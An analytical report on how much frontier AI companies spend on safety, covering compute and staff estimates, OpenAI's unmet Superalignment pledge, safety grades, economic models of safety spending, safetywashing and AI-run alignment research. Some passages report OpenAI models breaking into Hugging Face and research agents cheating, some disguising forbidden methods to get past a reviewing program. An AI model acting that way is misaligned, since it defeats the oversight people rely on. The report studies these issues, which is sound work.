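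What a company learns also depends on which users try the model. Security engineers may quickly discover that a model can break into a server, but they are unlikely to find out how it responds to a lonely teenager. To learn that, a company needs ordinary volunteers and enough time to see whether their behaviour changes. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add a trial stage for users who want to give direct feedback. People who volunteer for such a trial may still be more confident with AI, and more alert to its faults, than most of the public.

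A company also has to be willing to stop a release because of a trial's results. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but withdrew its long-running model when the model misbehaved. Bostrom makes the same point about safety tests in general, saying that their value depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

Limited release can also reduce the harm caused by delay. Someone waiting for a new cancer drug needs the scientists developing it to have the best available AI, but gains little if millions of people can also use the same model to write emails. A company could give medical researchers early access under close monitoring, which could preserve much of the benefit while it kept testing the model for public release. It would forgo some revenue in the meantime, and it could not use patients' urgent need as a reason to release the model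 to everyone.

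## What companies now give to safety, and whether pledges held

The need to make AI companies put safety first depends partly on how much they already do voluntarily. Companies publish so little about this that outsiders have estimated it by searching staff profiles and counting blog posts. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic and covers a single week.

### Compute

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety. It published the estimate that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much research its AI does and how closely it oversees its agents. The safety work included alignment, interpretability and model evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*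 (2026). The share is close to that of the imaginary company with 100 units of compute, which started with 4 of its 69 research units in safety.

The 6% figure excludes the compute used to serve customers. Safety research probably used between 4% and 5% of all the compute Anthropic ran. Bengio and Hinton's group asked for a third of budgets, which is more than five times the published figure, but a company could devote a much larger share of its salaries to safety than of its compute.

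Anthropic counted mixed work as capability, which also lowered the figure. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather have pacing rules label too much work as capability than too little.

One week is a short sample, and safety's share can change even if safety work doesn't. Suppose a company uses 100 chips for research, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. When the run ends and those 40 chips go to serving customers, safety's share of research rises from 6% to 10%, although the safety team still has 6 chips.

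Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Infobae, Globes and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reported that safety received 12% of the compute used for research led by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that research led by AI used 12% of all research compute. The first reading is more likely, because several outlets reported it within a day or so of the release and it fits Ghaffary's description of a range from 6% to 12% depending on the type of research. If it's right, safety gets a larger share of compute in Anthropic's AI-led research than in its research as a whole.

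Anthropic says it chose to measure compute partly because it is among the easiest inputs to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But the company made the compute estimate itself. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants outside auditors to check such figures regularly.

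### Staff and publications

Safety staff made up about 3.4% of employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to a column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson that Mint carried in March 2026. After the leading companies declined to tell her how many people they employ on safety, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety among the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

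OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its own staff left out many people whose daily work is reducing risk, because safety is part of every key team's job. Its website gives a number in the hundreds. Public profiles do miss people, especially at companies where many researchers have the same vague job title. Glass.ai tried to compensate by counting generously, including temporary fellows and people who had reported bugs for a reward. Even if it missed two safety workers for every one it found, the share would be only about 10%.

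Headcount is also a weak measure of results. Olson treats it as a sign of neglect that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. But she also mentions that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize.

A third approach is to look at what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog analysis from January, covers 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The blogger used an AI model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's output over time. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which had a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three.

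The decline at Anthropic may mean only that its product teams started to write more. The blogger admits this, and also that the method counts a short post as much as a major paper. Titles can also mislead, and each company decides what to put on its blog. The analysis is better evidence of how companies present themselves than of how they spend money.

### No figure for interface research

No frontier AI company publishes the share of its money, staff or compute that goes to human-interface research. The closest published figure is the headcount of the Anthropic Institute, which studies AI's effects on society and started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. They came from three existing groups that worked on dangerous-capability testing, effects on society, and economics. The institute plans to study how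 people can keep control of AI systems that improve themselves, which overlaps with interface research. But it also plans to study jobs, misuse and the values that models express, none of which requires designing or testing an interface.

A published total might not help much, because it could include design work meant only to make products popular. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in early 2026 and became one of the institute's first recruits, warned that OpenAI was optimising its models for engagement over users' welfare.

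### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI called the team its main bet but said many others would contribute.

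Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work all said it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between, but executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

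Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Most said it got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned, while one said the team had lacked compute from the start. Leike supported the claim of a shortage under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions.

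It is harder to say that OpenAI broke its promise, because it was unclear what OpenAI had promised. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%, and offered three possible readings. News reports added to the confusion. The South China Morning Post, for example, left out the words "to date", which made the pledge sound like a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would acquire over four years.

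The readings give very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its supply each year, reaching 800 in the fourth.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
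| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount in total, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

Safety research would get 15 times as much compute under the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge as under the least generous. Under the least generous reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to fulfill the pledge, more than three years after it disbanded its Superalignment team.

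OpenAI also widened the range of work that could count toward the pledge. On the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI". LatestLY reported that Altman, that August, described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. OpenAI told a group of senators that it had never meant the compute for one team alone. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said in it that other teams would contribute. But those teams were to work on controlling superintelligence, while "safety efforts" could also include filtering ChatGPT's answers.

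To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much went to safety in each later year, and which work counted. OpenAI has published none of this. But Kahn's sources establish that the team OpenAI had put at the centre of its plan couldn't get the chips it asked for.

A New Yorker profile of Altman in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, described disbanded safety teams and shifting commitments at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Altman told the magazine that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. He also said that some people want a leader who never changes his mind, in a field that changes extremely fast. That is a reasonable defence of moving compute around as researchers learn more, but it is also a reason to give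 little weight to any four-year promise that he can revise alone.

OpenAI also refused computing power to researchers outside safety. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that researchers applied to top executives for computing credits, and that those who didn't work on language models often got too little or none. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video models also felt neglected. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term research still received most of the company's compute. Under this system, a promise to one group holds only as long as the executives want to keep it. In December 2025, Altman had declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT.

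### Grades and weakened promises

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, also grades AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research and disclosures, plus a survey that five of the companies completed. The grades follow the American school scale, from A (best) to F (fail).

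| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D− overall, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade had slipped from a C+ in the winter index. The lowest marks were for existential safety, which covers work to keep control of increasingly capable systems.

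These grades reward companies for writing and publishing policies rather than for what they spend, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* adds that customers can't tell from a good disclosure mark how a model will behave or whether it will resist attack. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let others download and adapt their models, since the businesses using those models can add their own safeguards.

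The institute also isn't neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when announcing the results that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the reviewers included Stuart Russell and other researchers with serious concerns about advanced AI. A panel that doubted the danger would probably have given better marks for existential safety. The ranking of the companies may be more reliable than the marks, because the same reviewers judged every company.

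The index's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made the promise conditional on what competitors do. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies, and Anthropic has openly explained why it changed its own. The reviewers called the changes moving the goalposts. A defender could answer that a company should correct a promise it now thinks was a mistake. Still, all four companies had made these promises freely, and they loosened them as their models were becoming more powerful, which is when the promises were meant to matter.

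### The shift after Hugging Face

Within weeks of the index, OpenAI slowed its training anyway. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company put its largest training run on hold and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on its newest models for two weeks. Altman called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

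Part of the effort went into monitoring. OpenAI's new system uses detectors that need little compute to scan a model's internal activity as it works, and passes anything suspicious to AI agents that investigate. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the figure isn't a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, so it shouldn't be confused with the 2023 pledge. If the monitored work takes 30 units of compute, the monitors need about 6 more. The extra compute makes the company safer, but it goes to guarding today's models and gives safety researchers no more for new experiments.

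The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded another safety team at the end of July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The team assessed catastrophic risks, and its work was reportedly divided among senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Dividing the work doesn't necessarily reduce it, but when safety is everyone's job, as Anthropic also described it when it objected to Glass.ai's count, outsiders can no longer tell whether a company is doing more or less of it than the year before.

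Anthropic at first said it had no need to slow down. By November it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run models. The move therefore took effort directly away from capability work and serving customers. More than 100 people is also a large number compared with the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found in March, even if the true number of safety staff was several times higher.

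Some of the new work protects Anthropic as well as the public. The company has set up restricted computing clusters to make its models and algorithmic secrets harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. This counts as safety work because a thief could misuse a stolen model, but any company with valuable secrets would want to do much of it anyway. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 100 went to security and how many to alignment, or how long they will stay.

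Both shifts are evidence that companies can put safety first without a law. OpenAI interrupted valuable training, and Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's decision. Altman says he would be willing to tell investors that a decision went against their financial interest for the good of humanity. But the same executives can reverse these decisions as quickly as they made them, and outsiders have no agreed measure for detecting a reversal. OpenAI never published figures for the target it set in 2023, and Anthropic published a figure in 2026 without setting a target. To hold a company to a voluntary promise, outsiders would need a target, published figures and a fixed definition of what counts.

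## How much safety research is worth buying

Bengio and Hinton's group offered no calculation to support its safety target of one third. Two economists have studied parts of this problem. Charles Jones of Stanford asks how much a society should spend to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Li Gan of Texas A&M asks whether a company should take the compute for extra safety research from serving customers or from capability research. Both assume that the spending improves safety somewhat, and their answers depend on that assumption.

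### What a society should be willing to pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the price governments already put on safety. US agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million, which reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. The US economy produces about $85,000 per person a year, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove a 1% risk that AI kills everyone.

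Spending won't remove all of the risk, however, and people can spread the cost over the years before the danger arrives. In Jones's main case the risk is 1%, it arrives in ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on. If n is total spending, counted in years of GDP, then

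remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ.

A typical 40-year-old American will have about 30 years left to live when the danger arrives, and Jones values those years today at about 120 times a year's output. A 1% chance of losing them is equivalent to losing 1.2 years' output. Since only half the risk is removable, the removable part is worth 0.6 years' output. A rough rule for the share of GDP to spend each year is

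share ≈ value of removable risk − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years until the danger),

which gives 0.6 − 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.4, or 40%. The rule overshoots when the amounts are this large, because each further dollar removes less risk and is more painful to give up. The exact answer is 15.8% of GDP a year.

Over ten years, that spending adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, and it lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. Jones assumes the money achieves rather little, but he still finds it worth spending because everyone's life is at stake.

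| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

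More effective safety research can raise or lower the amount worth spending on it. If spending a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, much of the money is wasted and it makes sense to spend less. If it removes 80%, a smaller sum removes most of that risk.

The best amount to spend is zero when effectiveness × years × value of removable risk is less than 1. In the main case the product is 3. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and varying most of the other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in nearly two thirds of the runs and zero in a third. Jones chose the ranges himself, so the average reflects his own uncertainty more than any measurement.

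In a profile by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on safety research and suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund it. He compares this with Covid-19, which he estimates killed about 0.3% of those infected or at risk. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

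Growiec and Prettner's economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also gives a high figure. In their model, a planner facing a 1% risk would pay at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. But this figure assumes that the payment removes the risk completely.

Neither model estimates what share of a company's budget should go to its safety team. The spending in Jones's model could go to anything that lowers the risk, including inspections or international institutions.

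### Which compute to take

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. It covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The company starts with a split of 50%, 5% and 45%. If it keeps those shares throughout, the chance in the model that people permanently lose control of AI is 75%.

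An imaginary regulator tries to make that chance as small as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the period, or about two months' worth. No advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of capability, but it also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer and makes customers wait longer for the finished model.

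Once that model is finished, capability research stops and frees half the company's chips. Whether safety research should take its compute from customers or from capability research depends largely on how many of those chips can then serve customers. If all of them can, the customers' share of the company's chips rises from 45% to 95%, so customers lose a great deal from each month of delay. If none can, for example because the company built them for training, the share stays at 45% and customers lose much less. Taking safety compute from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if the customers' share after completion is above 63.5%, and more if it is below.

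The figure comes from assuming that the value of service rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute is worth twice as much. Gan makes the comparison at a point where safety already gets 14.8% of compute and customers get 35.2%. If the customers' share then rises to 63.5%, the value of their service grows by √(63.5 ÷ 35.2) − 1, or 34%. At that gain, the two sources cost the same for each unit of risk they remove.

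| | All freed chips can serve customers | None can |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' share after completion | 95% | 45% |
| Gain in service at completion | 64% | 13% |
| Risk removed per unit of service lost, if customers pay | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Risk removed per unit of service lost, if capability research pays | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Cheaper source | Customers | Capability research |

If customers are paying and safety research gets a fixed 14.8% of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. Doing the safety work early lowers it to 51%. Safety then starts with more than a third of all compute and drops to 5% by the midpoint of the capability gains. Early work helps more because its findings protect against all the danger still to come, and because customers lose less while chips are scarcer and models weaker. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers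 it to 14%.

Whether compute for extra safety research should come from capability research or from customers is less certain than these results suggest. When capability research has a larger share of compute, taking one percentage point from it causes less delay. If its share exceeds 64%, the compute should come from capability research even when customers could use every freed chip. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capability work to do more safety research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, and OpenAI's research share was only about half in 2025. A regulator willing to take much more compute from customers should eventually cut capability research too, because customers with little compute left suffer more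 from each further cut.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the starting shares, the square roots, and a tenfold rise in both research speed and quality of service. The six-month doubling time for compute matches Anthropic's recent spending but is a fast case.

The most important assumption is how productive safety research is. The worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, instead of 75%, under rules that require a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that a model is safe. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would produce that 40%, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The fall to 51% therefore shows how to use productive safety research, but isn't evidence that the research is productive. In one of Gan's more pessimistic cases, safety research is weak, its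 results carry over poorly to stronger models, and it also speeds up capability. A fixed safety share within the same service limit then leaves a 98% chance of catastrophe.

### Whether money becomes safety

Safety research needs people as well as chips. At $1 million per researcher, the $310 billion a year that Jones recommends would pay for 310,000 researchers, about 800 times the safety staff that Glass.ai counted at four leading companies. A sudden increase in funding would mostly raise the pay of existing researchers until universities and companies had trained more.

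There is little hard evidence of a shortage. Chen, Wen and Kirchner write in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that human researchers' time still limits work on common faults in models, but they don't measure this. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly ran short of chips instead. Extra compute can also have diminishing returns. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

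Some spending on safety research also advances capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and a better product in others. Gan tested how much a regulator would gain from knowing about such side effects before fixing the shares. When all freed chips could serve customers, not knowing about them could leave the chance of catastrophe almost six percentage points higher than necessary. Finding out whether safety research was weak did not narrow that gap. Knowing about side effects helps because a safety project that also advances capability causes less delay, so the regulator could give safety research a larger share.

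Side effects also make progress hard to measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety tests measure anything that ordinary capability tests don't. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of about two dozen chat models, then checked how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%.

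| Safety test | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
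| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report better scores on those tests and present them as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They attribute it partly to public relations, but also to researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants, and to people who tend to accept anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

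A safety test that correlates with capability can still measure something good, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. But the company would probably have made that improvement without a safety budget. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that persist or get worse as models grow, and their results make sycophancy and dangerous knowledge strong candidates. They also want every new safety test to be published with its correlation with capability.

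Their models are now old, and a later study found a less simple pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Three of the tests covered enough models to compare, and they ranked the same 18 models quite differently, so no single score can stand for "safety". Results also depended on how a test was scored. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to label recordings of agents as safe or unsafe. Models' overall accuracy on the two kinds of recording correlated at 0.71 with their general knowledge, but their success at recognising safe recordings correlated at only 0.16. On R-Judge's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe recordings from unsafe ones to some extent.

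A company that had to hit a target on such a test could raise its score without making anything safer. But targeted safety work can produce improvements that a company wouldn't get just by building a bigger model. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, found little connection between that tendency and general capability. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, was highly capable but chose harmful actions much less often than most models that ranked above it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict.

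Those improvements may not reduce the total danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the far weaker GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons. A model might refuse a larger share of dangerous requests than its predecessor yet still do more harm through the few it accepts.

### How safety research could backfire

Some critics think safety research can make a disaster more likely. *When is AI safety research harmful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this research makes AI better at doing what people want, and that companies are more likely to deploy more capable systems. If safety is very hard to achieve, a system that its makers believe is safe probably isn't.

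Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety research halves the chance that a released model causes a disaster, from 20% to 10%. If the research also reassures a cautious company, making it 80% likely to release the model instead of 30%, the overall chance of disaster rises from 6% to 8%. But if a company was already 90% likely to release the model and now certainly will, the overall chance falls from 18% to 10%. The argument that safety research can increase risk therefore applies mainly to companies that would otherwise hold back. Four leading companies have weakened their promises to pause, which makes the second case more realistic. An outside body that decided on releases could also stop a company from treating modest progress as permission to release. The forum post itself accepts that more research is always better if safety failures come in degrees.

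*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024) criticises safety work inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Remmelt argues that researchers there can't keep up with increasingly complex models, and that their methods for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products. Remmelt adds that studying a dangerous ability can give colleagues the idea of building it. Benjamin Hilton, whose organisation advertises jobs at these companies, replied that working there can be the best career step for some people, even in roles outside safety. Their disagreement is partly about where researchers should work. Remmelt's worries about products and colleagues would be weaker if the same people worked at a university or a public institute, though they might then have less access to the newest models.

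*Safety isn't safety without a social model*, another forum post, agrees that technical safety advances sometimes make humanity less safe, but argues that speeding up AI doesn't always reduce safety. Its writer was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the public could start coming to terms with AI.

A costly new safeguard may help careless companies get ahead if only careful ones adopt it, but this is more a reason to make safeguards cheap or compulsory than a reason not to invent them. Repairing visible faults may also remove warnings that would have persuaded people to stop developing AI. But that objection would apply to almost any repair, and it makes sense only if one is confident that a fatal fault will remain and that the public would act on the warnings.

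### Safety research done by AI

AI can now do some of this research, which may do more to ease the shortage of researchers than any hiring budget. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working with Anthropic, gave teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce a known fault, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the result with the others. A separate program scored the trained model on several safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A further test, which the agents never saw, checked whether the improvement was real.

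The agents' best methods beat the untrained model on that hidden test for all ten faults, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven faults the humans tackled, after about six hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents were much cheaper. Each cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for the experiments, while each human earned $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, a 48-hour run by five agents would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day.

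A weaker AI also helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an alignment test, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full training. The test covered only the ten faults under study, so the score doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of Anthropic's safety work.

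Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when people supplied the starting idea. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal to research with AI, especially in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because *Aligning Autoresearch* had agents create new tests, whereas Chen and colleagues gave their agents tests that people had already chosen. So AI seems able to supply plenty of labour once somebody has decided what to measure. People who can make that decision well may become the scarcest part of a safety team, and spending more on agents won't produce more of them.

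Checking the agents is another job for people. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but some agents disguised a forbidden method to try to get it past the program that reviewed their plans. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that research agents were bad at finding such hacks.

Honest agents could still mislead people about safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. They point out that nobody can safely test a very powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. People have to infer its behaviour from indirect tests, and they often misjudge such evidence. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers could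 make this worse, because the remaining errors will be those that reviewers tend to miss.

Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. If three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. If one shared flaw causes all the mistakes, they will miss it once in ten. A company that combined hundreds of AI-written studies as if they were independent could become extremely confident without good reason, which is how safety research would backfire according to the forum post. Bowkis and colleagues think that agents must learn to do this kind of work reliably before people depend on them, and that researchers don't yet know how to train them for it.

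A company with thousands of cheap agents would also need its safety budget to cover chips for their experiments, so Gan's question about where safety compute should come from would become more pressing. Capability researchers can use the same agents, and they usually get quicker feedback because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. Chen and colleagues worry that safety will therefore improve more slowly than capability. Their own experiments took half an hour, but some of the worst faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. More chips would let researchers run many days-long experiments at once, but each would still take days.

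## Experiments on whether better interfaces reduce harm

Money spent on interface research does little good unless a better interface makes the same model less harmful. The cleanest test is to give different groups of people the same model with different interfaces. Only some of the experiments below do this, and several used models that are now old.

### A chatbot and a tutor built on the same model

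In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe their trial, in which nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics in one of three ways. One group used a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used a tutor running on the same model, which had instructions to give hints instead of answers, along with some input from teachers. The third had only textbooks and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

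In practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% better. In the exam, the plain chatbot's users did 17% worse than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor's users did about the same as them. If pupils without AI had averaged 30 marks out of 100 both times, the results would look like this:

| | No AI | Plain chatbot | Tutor |
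|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 30 | 44 | 68 |
| Exam without AI | 30 | 25 | 30 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot often copied its answers, including wrong ones, without understanding them, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The tutor made pupils attempt the problems. It differed from the chatbot in both its hints and its input from teachers, so the trial can't separate the effects of the hints from those of the teachers' input.

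The tutor prevented the harm, but its users' large lead in practice disappeared in the exam. A school that judged the tutor by practice marks would have greatly overestimated its benefit. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so asking them wouldn't have corrected the mistake. The trial sessions covered only about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in three grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

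Pupils would copy fewer mistakes from a newer model, but copying correct answers doesn't teach them much either. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no reliable difference in how much university students learned with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because coursework rarely needed the stronger model. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's work while they have it but leaves their unaided skill unchanged or worse, and that the outcome depends heavily on the design.

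### When people make the AI's answers worse

A hospital or a bank, unlike a school, mainly wants the right decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together improved results when the person was better alone and worsened them when the AI was.

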